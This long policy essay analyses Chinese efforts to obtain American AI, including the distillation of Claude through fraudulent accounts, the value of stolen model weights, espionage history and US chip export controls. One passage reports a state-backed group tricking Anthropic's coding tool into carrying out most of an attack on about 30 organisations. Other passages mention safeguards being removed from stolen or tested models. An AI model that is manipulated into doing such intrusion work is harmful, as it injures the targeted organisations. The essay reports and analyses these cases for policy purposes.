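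Anthropic found that DeepSeek asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders, in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors. Every company that offers a chatbot in China has to obey the censors, so DeepSeek would have needed such answers whether or not an official knew where it got them. The requests are therefore not direct evidence that the state influenced the copying.

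In *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, the technology investor Xu (2026) describes distillation as a commercial shortcut for some companies rather than a national undertaking. Xu visited most of the leading Chinese developers, including the three that Anthropic had accused by then, and found that those that distilled did so because they lacked good training data. American developers buy such data from specialist firms that pay experts to solve problems, but China had no comparable industry. The three accused companies were independent, whereas Alibaba and ByteDance could use data from their other businesses.

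Anthropic's September figures weaken part of this account, since the largest operation in them was Alibaba's. Xu acknowledged that big companies might distil too, but thought they needed it far less. Yet Alibaba, which is rich and has plenty of data, apparently found it worthwhile to conduct 151 million exchanges. Its motive is still commercial, because it sells AI services and wants Qwen to compete with Claude.

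Distillation is also normal in the industry. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that many of the year's leading models were trained with it. Most developers distill models that they own or may lawfully use, which Anthropic calls legitimate. Others have been less careful about permission. In 2022 and 2023, American academics and small companies worried about terms that forbade them to train competing models on a service's answers, but they worried less when no developer took action against them. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a debate of several years over the line between standard practice and fraud.

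*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* extends the argument to American developers, who "distil" human experts by having them write out their reasoning. The comparison is weak because those experts agree to the work and are paid for it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* is more reasonable. It accepts that some Chinese companies abuse American services and that this should stop, but objects to the term "distillation attacks" because the phrase makes a standard research method sound criminal.

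The Chinese government denies the accusation. Uren reports that its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander". A commentary published by Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the memo as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI in line with American interests. That may be correct about Washington's motives, but it doesn't address the evidence about the accounts.

DeepSeek's researchers gave a more specific reply when *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. They told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model was trained on web pages that may include text written by such models. Their denial covers only the original R1 and OpenAI's models, so it could be true even if DeepSeek later copied Claude.

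Like Defense One, Axios and CyberScoop tied the copying more closely to the Chinese state than officials did. The White House memo of April 2026 blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China", but Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called them "China-backed actors". CyberScoop wrote that the scale of the copying showed it was a critical part of China's industrial policy, whereas the agencies had written about the companies' own development strategy.

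Evidence that a government had paid the companies, instructed them or shared staff with them would support calling these cases state targeting, as would proof that an intelligence service had received the copied data. A bill in Congress would require officials to document any material help from foreign governments. Until such evidence emerges, it is more accurate to describe these cases as copying by companies, with an unclear state role.

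### How the choice changes the answer

The agencies link DeepSeek and Moonshot each to models from four American developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI), and the other four Chinese companies each to models from two. If each pairing counts as one campaign, there were 16 in roughly two years, or an average of about two a year for each American developer.

If we require proof of state orders or support, none of the 16 qualifies. The recorded state attempts to obtain AI technology are then little more than Ding's theft and a few emails, and defence, aerospace and chips each have more.

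If probable awareness is enough, all 16 count. The four developers then average two incidents a year each, nearly ten times the rate of about 0.21 at the average American defence contractor's facility. AI's total is still far lower, at eight incidents a year against about 380 for aeronautics. These comparisons depend heavily on what is counted as an incident. Counting each of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts separately would give almost nine times the contractors' total for all technologies.

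The broader rule also raises the effort spent per target. In 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens for the output of its mid-range models. At that price, the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Moonshot and MiniMax took would have cost about $2 million to $6 million, though bulk subscriptions probably lowered the cost. That is within the $10 million that RAND assumes for a leading intelligence service's routine operation. If the state was not involved, this money was part of the two companies' development budgets.

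An analyst has to apply the same rule about commercial copying to every industry. Chinese chip companies have hired engineers who brought secrets with them, and manufacturers everywhere take rivals' products apart to see how they work. CSIS left more than 1,200 American lawsuits over intellectual property out of its list of Chinese espionage. An analyst who counts commercial copying of AI because it suits the Chinese government would have to add many of those cases too, so AI would gain much less on the older industries.

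Analysts could weight each campaign by the probability that the state ordered or supported it, rather than counting all of them or none. At the illustrative 14% used earlier for a government order, the 16 campaigns would count as about two. Doubling the probability would raise the count to four or five, which is still far too few to affect a ranking by total but enough to matter for an industry with so few companies.

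## What a state gains by stealing AI compared with other technology

A state gains little by stealing a valuable technology it cannot make work, and it has less reason to steal one if something nearly as good is on sale. The argument that AI is a top target leaves out these limits, because it rests on the assumption that states work hardest to steal whatever is most valuable. Research on espionage in other industries gives some idea of how much the limits matter.

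### What East Germany's spies achieved

The best measurement of the returns to espionage comes from the Cold War. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied the information that East German informants sent home from the West between 1970 and 1989. They estimated that without this information, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If East German productivity was 35% of the West German level, it would have been about 30% without the espionage.

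An earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the method in more detail. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, kept a database of 189,725 items from its informants, most of them tagged with keywords. The two economists used the keywords to assign items to 16 industries. They then tested whether industries that received more information gained on their West German counterparts over the next three years, allowing for patents and how far behind each industry started. As a check, they ran the same analysis for 18 other developed countries, which had received none of the information, and found no comparable gains.

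The gains came mainly from the few items the Stasi rated "very valuable". It graded about 40% of the items and gave only 2.8% of those this rating. Information also helped industries near West Germany's level far more than those a long way behind. The estimated effect was about six times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap as in the quarter with the second-largest. In the quarter with the largest gap, the effect could not be distinguished from zero.

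East Germany focused its spying on an industry its leaders wanted to make world-class, rather than on those that gained most from espionage. About two-thirds of the items that the economists could classify concerned computers and electronics. That industry was so far behind that West Germany's productivity lead over it still grew from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989. The 2017 version estimates that the lead would have reached 562% without the spying. This supports inferring China's targets from its plans, as some analysts do, because East Germany's spies followed their leaders' ambitions even where theft could only slow the industry's relative decline.

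Espionage seems to have weakened research at home. In the 2017 version, industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. But the economists put the benefit of espionage in 1988 at around 7.3 billion West German marks, far more than the foreign intelligence service's yearly operating budget of about 13.5 million West German and 17.5 million East German marks. They urge caution about these figures, but if the return was anywhere near that high, a state could afford to steal a lot of information that turned out to be useless.

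East Germany was also under a Western trade embargo and had few legal ways to get the same knowledge. China can hire, invest and buy much more freely, so it probably gains less from each theft than East Germany did.

### Why stolen designs are hard to build from

Stealing a design for a modern weapon may not help much with building it. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that a state copying a weapon needs laboratories, machinery, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects, which they call absorptive capacity. It also needs tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down, so it is hard to steal.

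Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts at copying. Imperial Germany matched Britain's *Dreadnought*, the most advanced battleship of its day, within three to five years, although it had little access to British technology. China had far better access to American stealth fighter technology. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data in 2007, 2009 and 2011, but Gilli and Gilli judged that its J-20 fighter was still inferior to the American F-22. China also spent about $22 billion on developing a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015. One of the engines exploded in a ground test in 2015, and three years later the engineers had reportedly not found out why.

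The Soviet Union had the same difficulty with submarine propellers. A spy ring told it how the US Navy made quiet ones, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. The Soviets eventually bought suitable machines from the Japanese company Toshiba, which violated Western export controls.

That episode also illustrates an objection to the theory. A critique in The Diplomat (2019) argues that governments impose export controls because technical barriers alone are not high enough to prevent copying. Export controls may therefore explain some of the delay that Gilli and Gilli attribute to complexity. In their reply, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), they stress that there is little room for error, since even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

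Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019) that political scientists had objected that a sufficiently determined state will find a way. He answered that experience takes a long time to build, however much a country wants the result. Later events give both sides some support. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* reports that in 2026 the J-20 began entering service with a Chinese engine that may be more powerful than the F-22's, though its reliability is unproven. That was about two decades after the F-22 entered service. A GE Aerospace executive credits China's progress on engines to its scale, engineering talent, legal transfers and espionage, according to 19FortyFive's *China’s 6th Generation ‘NGAD’ Stealth Fighters Have an Engine Problem*.

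The East German and Chinese cases both indicate that a country gains most from stealing technology when it can almost develop that technology itself. China's AI developers are in that position, but East Germany's electronics industry was not, and neither were China's engine makers when hackers began targeting their foreign rivals.

### What each asset is worth to a thief

The barriers that Gilli and Gilli describe are low for some of an AI company's property and high for the rest. The lifetimes in this table are rough estimates.

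| What the thief takes | What else the thief needs | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Suitable chips and software to run the model | Months |
| Training methods | Chips, data and a capable research team | Until others publish or rediscover them, often a year or more |
| Staff knowledge | A job offer the person will accept | A few years, unless the person keeps working at the frontier |
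| AI chip designs | A factory able to make the chips | One or two generations of chips |
| Jet engine drawings | Special alloys, machine tools, test rigs, experienced workers | Decades |
| Plans for a lithography machine | Precision optics, a light source, many specialist suppliers | A decade or more |

Stolen model weights require the least extra work to use. Gilli and Gilli consider software one of the hardest parts of a modern fighter to copy, because it has to fit that aircraft's hardware exactly. Model weights run on chips that many organisations own. The Chinese open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers in a model. If each takes up one byte, about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips can hold a copy. An intelligence service could easily find that many, though a company serving millions of customers would need far more.

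But model weights lose their value quickly. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index of ability since September 2024. At that rate, a stolen model would fall eight points behind the frontier in about seven months, which is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The value of the theft depends more on how soon the state's own models catch up. If they are eight months behind and the state needs two months to steal the model and put it to use, the stolen model would stay ahead of them for about six months.

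Training methods usually stay useful longer, because a company can apply a better method to every model it trains afterwards. They are also easier to carry away. The thief still needs a team that can use them, which excludes most countries but not China. The Stasi's grades suggest that a few such secrets could be worth more than thousands of ordinary documents, so the amount stolen is a poor measure of a theft's value.

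Some of what a rival needs is tacit knowledge held by staff, and the best way to get it is to hire them. Andrea Gilli told Gady that a country cannot reproduce a modern weapon by kidnapping one key engineer, because the know-how is spread over too many people. Frontier AI teams are much smaller than the workforce behind a fighter jet, so a few well-chosen recruits could bring a larger share of the knowledge a rival needs.

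The tacit knowledge in chipmaking is mostly in manufacturing. A thief with Google chip designs like those Linwei Ding took would still need a manufacturer that could make the chips at an acceptable cost. The machines that print the most advanced chips are even harder to copy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that had not yet produced a working chip. A state has to spend years collecting the drawings, parts and people to build such a machine, but it could in principle steal an AI model by copying a file.

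### How much time a theft would save

Estimates of America's AI lead over China in 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, and never less than four. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded the gap had "effectively closed", since the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

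CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate than DeepSeek's. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, so developers could not prepare for those. It is part of a government with an interest in showing an American lead, but Epoch AI's independent figure is similar.

The gap also depends heavily on the task. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on one mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, the scores were about 32% and 71%. A state that already had DeepSeek V4 would therefore gain very little mathematical ability by stealing GPT-5.5, but a lot of hacking ability.

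These comparisons cover only models that companies have released. If a company's best internal model is three months ahead of its best product, a thief who took the internal model would gain 11 months instead of eight. Even 11 months is short compared with the two decades between the F-22 and a J-20 with a comparable engine.

### Cheaper ways to get much of it

A state should compare theft with the next best way of getting the same technology. If stealing a model's weights would save eight months of development, but distillation and hiring would save five anyway, the theft gains the state only three months.

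Open models are a good substitute for theft for some states, but not for China. Epoch AI found in spring 2026 that the best open models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. Russia or Iran can download something close to the frontier for free. But Chinese companies make most of the best open models, so China already has them and lacks whatever the American companies still do better. Published papers help China more, because its researchers can use them at once, but the leading American companies now publish fewer of their methods.

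Paid access gives a state nearly the best models on the market, and China's hackers have used it. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers tricked Anthropic's coding tool into attacking about 30 organisations, and the AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. The group didn't need to steal the model to use it for the attacks, but it had to work on Anthropic's computers, where the company could notice the attacks and expose them.

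The seller can also cut off access. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models worldwide after the American government required licences to supply them to foreigners. If a state steals a model's weights, nobody can switch the model off or watch what the state asks it, and the state can remove the safeguards. For an intelligence service, secrecy and control may be better reasons to steal a model than the few months the theft would save.

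Recruitment is the most attractive substitute for stealing methods. It is often legal, and the recruit can answer questions that no document covers.

### What would make the prize larger

A state would gain most by stealing a model that speeds up AI research. Suppose an American company doubles its pace with such a model, while a Chinese rival eight months behind continues at the old pace. After a year, the American company has made 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and its rival 12, so the gap has grown from eight months' worth to 20. If the rival stole the model early, it might keep up, provided it had enough chips to run the research. Thiergart and colleagues expect that at this stage a company's best models will be worth more for its own research than for sale. The company might then keep them to itself, and a foreign state could neither buy access nor train its own models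 on their answers.

Stolen weights would also lose value faster if research sped up, but this would matter less if the thief could use the model to help develop better ones. East Germany's experience suggests that a country that relies on stolen results may neglect its own research. A government that wants self-sufficiency, as China's does, might prefer methods that its own developers can build on.

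Strong hacking ability already makes a model more valuable. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was weak at exploiting software flaws. It also describes a test in which models had to complete 32 steps to get through a simulated company network. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had turned off some of the American models' safeguards, so the results are a good guide to what a thief would get, though they are unfair to Kimi K3 as a comparison of ordinary use.

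The open model Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which also limits the value of stealing a model. A patient attacker who can try the same network many times may find the open model good enough. A stolen model would matter most against well-defended targets, where a failed attempt could alert the victim.

### Reasons to break in other than copying

States also steal weapon designs to learn how to defeat the weapons. Gilli and Gilli describe how armed forces develop countermeasures to rivals' weapons, and an air force can do that with data on the F-35 even if its country could never build one. This helps explain why defence firms attract so much espionage even though their products are so hard to copy. Similarly, an army with a copy of its rival's target-identification model could privately test millions of inputs until it found some that fooled the model.

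A state would often need to know only how a rival's forces use AI, including which decisions they leave to a model and what they do when it fails. Defence ministries and their contractors hold most of the records of this. An attempt to obtain those records would count as targeting government or defence, even though the state was interested in AI.

A state can benefit from sabotaging technology it can't use. Russia and Iran have few of the chips needed to train frontier models, so they would gain little from stealing training methods but could still benefit from slowing an American project. China has more to gain from theft, but if it expected an American company to automate AI research first, delaying that company by six months might be worth as much as catching up by six months. Sabotage could also provoke retaliation, so a state has good reason to save it for a crisis.

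### Where this suggests states put their effort

China has good reason to want American AI, and its AI developers could use what they stole better than its engine makers could. But each theft of a model's weights would save China only months, and it can get part of the benefit without stealing them. Most of its effort to acquire American AI will therefore probably go into hiring, paid access and stealing methods from individuals. Large operations to steal weights should be rare and aimed mostly at models that companies withhold or that are unusually good at hacking or research. Chip machinery and jet engines should attract longer campaigns, because there are fewer substitutes and a thief has to keep returning for details.

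The effort a state puts into stealing a technology partly reflects how hard it is to take. If one conversation with a researcher can convey a training method while an engine takes five years of hacking and recruitment, a state could value the two equally and still put far more effort into the engine. Long campaigns therefore don't prove that a state wants engines more than AI.

This reasoning suggests that other states steal less AI technology. Russia and Iran can use open models for most purposes and would gain more from sabotage or from spying on military users. North Korea can steal money more easily than it could profit from a stolen model.

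This account would be less convincing if a state ran a large, sustained operation to steal the weights of an ordinary commercial model that it could have bought access to, because that would suggest that states value possessing a model far more than the months saved by stealing it. It would also be less convincing if thorough searches of the companies' networks over the next two years found no increase in attempts to steal withheld models, even though China remained well behind in hacking ability. That would suggest that a model's value attracts less effort to steal it than most people in the debate assume.

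The most direct test would be a list of what a state had asked its spies to get. Such lists have existed, as in East Germany, where the optical equipment maker Carl Zeiss Jena ordered "documents and samples of the 1-megabit chip" from the Stasi in November 1986, and informants had supplied the technology by September 1988. If a comparable Chinese list came to light and hardly included AI training methods, the prediction about China would be wrong.

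## How fear of losing the AI lead shapes export controls

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips, and to the machines that make them, since October 2022. The officials behind the restrictions want to protect an American lead in AI over rival states. People who use this competitive-advantage framing judge a policy by its effect on that lead. Theft matters to them because a stolen model or method shortens the lead, but most of the argument for export controls has little to do with spying.

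### The argument and its premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. AI gives the country that leads in it a lasting military and economic advantage.
2. Rivals, above all China, are taking the technology on which the American lead depends.
3. Export controls can slow those rivals down.
4. The benefit of slowing them is greater than the cost of the controls.

Only premise 2 depends directly on how intensively states target AI. Premise 1 is about how long a lead lasts and what it is good for. America leads China by seven or eight months on the better estimates. That is hardly a lasting lead unless the leader can use AI to speed up its own research. Premise 3 depends on whether China can make chips, smuggle them or rent them abroad. Theft affects premise 4 indirectly, because it changes how much a given control achieves.

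The argument also works without premise 2. If China stole nothing and its own researchers were closing the gap, a government that accepted the other three premises would still want to deny those researchers chips. Heavy theft alone is not enough to justify chip controls, since better security at AI companies would be a more obvious response. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, said its latest rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS 2026). The announcement did not mention stolen models.

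### What Washington controls

| Target of the control | Main steps | Effect on someone who has already stolen a model |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Licences for sales to China since 2022, and to Chinese companies elsewhere since 2023 | Small for a few copies, large for mass use |
| Chip-making tools | Licences since 2022, with separate Dutch and Japanese rules | Limits China's own chip supply in later years |
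| Remote use of chips | Licences since 19 November 2026 | Limits large rented clusters abroad |
| Model weights | Category created in January 2025, removed in November 2026 | None |

The United States has expanded its controls as buyers found ways round them. The first rules covered shipments to China, so a Chinese company could still buy chips through a subsidiary in another country. A year later BIS required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China or any other country under an American arms embargo, wherever the company operated (*More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*). In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). But Chinese companies could still rent chips that someone else owned.

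The rule of 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres already doing this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS also now requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it fears buyers there will pass them on, but it exempts customers with American headquarters from this requirement.

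BIS set the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of these chips. If 20 of them can hold a model as large as Kimi K3, a Chinese company could rent enough to run nearly 40 copies without triggering the rule. The threshold applies to each data centre, or group of linked ones, so the company could in principle rent as many again elsewhere. The rule is therefore aimed at large training projects and mass services, and would do little to stop a thief from running one stolen model.

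Washington has also loosened the controls at times. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences to export some chips, including the H200, to China. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) allowed shipments of a product to China and Macau to reach half the number sold for use in the United States. They also required an independent laboratory to test every shipment and applicants to list any remote users in China and seven other places. Either the government wasn't very worried about premise 3 when it offered these terms, or it thought that selling the chips would do more for the American lead than withholding them.

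Attempts to control the models themselves have been brief. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week in office. The rule would have set up worldwide licensing for chips and for the weights of the most capable closed models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS formally removed the category for model weights in November 2026, two months after the NSA, CISA and FBI had warned about the copying of American models. The removal did not conflict with that warning, because an export licence requirement restricts companies that want to send their weights abroad but does not stop anyone from stealing them.

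The directive that led Anthropic to disable its two best models in June 2026 required a licence before any foreign person could use them, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski link the directive to the models' ability to find serious software flaws. The government apparently feared what foreigners would do with the models, and would have feared this even if nobody had ever tried to steal one.

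### The bill before Congress

Congress wants to put stricter controls into law. A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). It includes versions of three earlier bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and remote use would need a licence by law.
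- The Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced chips after export, by location or by inventory checks.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more chip-making tools. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes a period of 150 days for them to align their rules, and a requirement that firms such as ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China.

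Fear of espionage helped these measures gain support. Shepardson and Freifeld write that the measures gained momentum after revelations about a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of the company Megaspeed. American officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. Nothing in the affair so far suggests that anyone stole a model or a chip design, so the episode shows that premise 2 can influence votes even when the evidence for it has little to do with the measure.

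### Smuggling

At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally. In one American court case, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors alleged that people involved in the scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In another case, prosecutors charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. One of the companies involved, Janford Realtor, had never sold any property.

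The think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range suggests that little is known about the scale of the smuggling. Even 10,000 chips would be enough to run 500 copies of a model that needs 20 chips per copy.

It is harder to tell how much of this smuggling is state targeting. The traders in both cases seem to have been motivated by money, and the charges named no intelligence officer. The final buyers may have included Chinese universities, companies and military suppliers. Smuggling also differs from stealing a design because the buyer gets a working product without learning how to make it.

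The amount of smuggling depends on what the controls prohibit. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced the Texas case, in which some of the smuggled chips were Nvidia H200s. The same day, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. A shipment that was a crime in the spring could have been a licensed sale a year later, so an analyst who used smuggling to track Chinese demand for chips would have to account for every change in the rules.

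### Measures against distillation

American law has no obvious remedy for distillation, and Lohn is unsure that existing laws cover it. A statute signed in January 2023 lets the president sanction foreigners who steal American trade secrets on a significant scale, but a company would struggle to show that the answers it sells to millions of customers are secret. The use of fraudulent accounts and stolen credit cards is easier to prosecute, but the people who used them are in China, and prosecutors would rarely get them to court.

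Washington could put companies that copy American models on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American goods to listed organisations, but the results so far are discouraging. BIS listed Z.AI, then called Zhipu, in January 2025, and the agencies accuse it of extracting billions of tokens from American models by the middle of 2026. Listing makes it harder for a company to buy chips, but its employees can still open accounts under false names to use American models.

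Requiring licences for foreign users would target distillation more directly but would be difficult to apply. Under the June directive, Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so everyone lost access. A narrower rule might require companies to verify the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of output. Customers who split their purchases among thousands of accounts, as MiniMax and others allegedly did, would escape this check unless the companies also shared information about suspicious accounts. The companies' own technical defences have probably done more to prevent copying than any legal measure.

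### When theft is heavy

If China regularly steals model weights, chip controls do nothing to stop an intelligence service from using a stolen model for hacking, since that takes only a few dozen chips. But the controls matter a great deal if China wants to use the model widely or to automate research. An American company with 500,000 chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model as a Chinese thief with 50,000. This is a good argument for tighter controls, and Anthropic and other supporters of them rely on it.

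Stolen methods are different because they save computing power. Suppose American companies have 300,000 chips and methods that get three times as much out of each chip as China's older methods do. This gives them the equivalent of 900,000 chips running the older methods. Suppose too that controls cut China's supply from 300,000 chips to 100,000. The table gives China's computing power in the same units, with the American advantage in brackets.

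| | China steals no methods | China steals the methods |
|---|---|---|
| No chip controls | 300,000 (3 to 1) | 900,000 (1 to 1) |
| Chip controls | 100,000 (9 to 1) | 300,000 (3 to 1) |

With both theft and controls, China ends up with 300,000, the same as with neither. Theft has therefore cancelled the controls for anyone worried about China building a particular thing, such as a model that can break into power grids. Controls are still worth as much as before to anyone concerned about the lead, because they triple the American advantage with or without theft. People who disagree about whether theft makes chip controls more or less useful may be asking different questions. These figures are invented, and real controls don't stop every chip.

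Distillation also saves computing power, but only in part of the work. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, and the top estimate for the tokens Moonshot and MiniMax copied together is 400 billion. Training K2 once on all of them would take about 7.7 × 10²² operations. A thousand of Nvidia's older H100 chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, could finish in a little over two days, and no plausible export control can prevent a training run that small.

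But the first stage of K2's training used 15.5 trillion tokens, nearly 40 times as many, and would take the same thousand chips about three months. The company also needs chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving its customers. Copying therefore reduces a Chinese developer's need for chips without removing it, so chip controls remain useful against a company that copies. They would be less useful if distillation were the core of Chinese development, as the agencies maintain, because a company that got most of its abilities from copied answers would need less computing power.

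### When theft is light

If China steals little, the case for chip controls has to rest on its ability to develop AI by itself. There is decent evidence that limited access to chips constrains this ability. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chip controls can't take away the talent, data and funding that ODNI credits for China's progress, but they can limit what Chinese researchers can do with them.

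If rivals stole little, one part of the argument would even be stronger. A rival that can't copy a method has to rediscover it through experiments, which use chips. In the table, controls leave China with 100,000 units when it steals nothing and 300,000 when it steals the methods. A government that wanted chip controls to hold China back would therefore also want AI companies to be well protected against theft.

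Officials take an unnecessary risk when they justify export controls by pointing to theft. If the theft turned out to be smaller than claimed, opponents could use that to attack the controls, even though the other three premises might still be sound. Officials who expect chip controls to deal with theft may also neglect security at AI companies, which by most accounts is too weak to stop a leading intelligence service.

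### Do controls drive theft?

Some critics think export controls cause part of the theft they are meant to counter. They argue that a company that cannot buy chips will smuggle them, and one short of computing power will look for shortcuts such as copying a rival's model. DCSA has written that foreign collectors try to bypass export restrictions.

DCSA's statement shows only that some collectors want things they can't buy, which is a weaker claim than the critics need. Those collectors might have tried to steal the designs even if the goods had been for sale, because buying finished chips is of limited help to a state that wants to make its own. East Germany's spies concentrated on electronics, but the Western embargo and the leaders' ambitions for the industry could each explain that.

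If export controls drove theft, attempts to steal chip and AI technology should have risen after the controls of October 2022, and some kinds did. The agencies say the first distillation campaigns had begun by late 2024, and Proofpoint saw three Chinese groups target Taiwan's chip industry in spring 2025, having previously seen only sporadic attempts. But other cases began before the controls. UMC took Micron's secrets around 2015, and Linwei Ding began copying Google's files in May 2022. The five-year campaign against the makers of a jet engine began in 2010, even though China had arranged to buy the finished engine a month earlier.

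The timing is also weak evidence of the controls' effect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the controls. ChatGPT gave every government a new reason to want AI technology, and nothing in the public record separates its effect from that of the controls. None of the main datasets counts attempts on AI companies by year, so nobody can show how large the rise was.

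A better test would compare restricted chip technology with unrestricted technologies that China wanted just as badly. Suppose that attempts on the chip technology rose from 40 a year to 80, while attempts on the unrestricted technologies rose from 40 to 60. The controls could then account for about 20 of the 40 extra attempts on chip technology. A researcher could use medicines or batteries as the comparison, although China's priorities may have changed for other reasons in the meantime.

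The loosening of export controls in January 2026 is a poor test of whether legal access to chips reduces copying. As of April, China had not bought the chips that Washington had cleared, so its developers' shortage presumably continued. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying in February and seven by September. Xu's visits to Chinese companies suggest that a lack of good training data, which is unrelated to export controls, also contributes to copying.

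Export controls almost certainly cause smuggling, because buyers would have no need to smuggle chips they could import legally. The controls probably also encourage some distillation, but there is no good public evidence that they have increased break-ins or the recruitment of insiders. Any theft they do cause should be weighed against their benefits under premise 4. The case for controls would fail only if China gained more from the extra theft than it lost by having fewer chips, and 140,000 smuggled chips give China much less than an open market would.

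### What the controls cost

Export controls reduce chip companies' sales. China accounted for about $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue, or 13%, in the year to January 2025. Faisal reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s there, and earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in its latest quarter. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Companies use such income to fund research, so lost sales could eventually weaken the lead that the controls are meant to protect.

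Defenders reply that demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so other customers will take what China cannot buy. The January rule is evidence for this, because it required licence applicants to show that sales to China would not delay American orders. The argument is less convincing for ASML, whose Chinese customers also buy machines for making ordinary chips, and it would fail if the AI boom ended. Nvidia, which has an obvious stake in the debate, lobbied successfully in 2025, with White House support, against an earlier restriction called the Gain AI Act.

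Controls may also speed up China's own chip industry. Chinese companies that once preferred Nvidia now have to plan for a supply that the US government can cut off, and their orders help Chinese chip makers improve. China apparently held back from buying H200s to protect those makers. But China made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the controls, and the restrictions on chip-making tools slow its progress. The controls probably weaken Chinese AI for some years and strengthen Chinese chip makers afterwards. That is a good trade only for someone who expects those years to be decisive, which depends on premise 1.

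China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, after Washington had extended its restrictions to companies owned by firms already on its lists. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* reports that each government then suspended its measure for a year. In July 2026 Beijing also objected to the three chip bills, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing would object whatever the bills' merits, but the rare-earth episode showed that it can hurt America in response to a control and get the control suspended.

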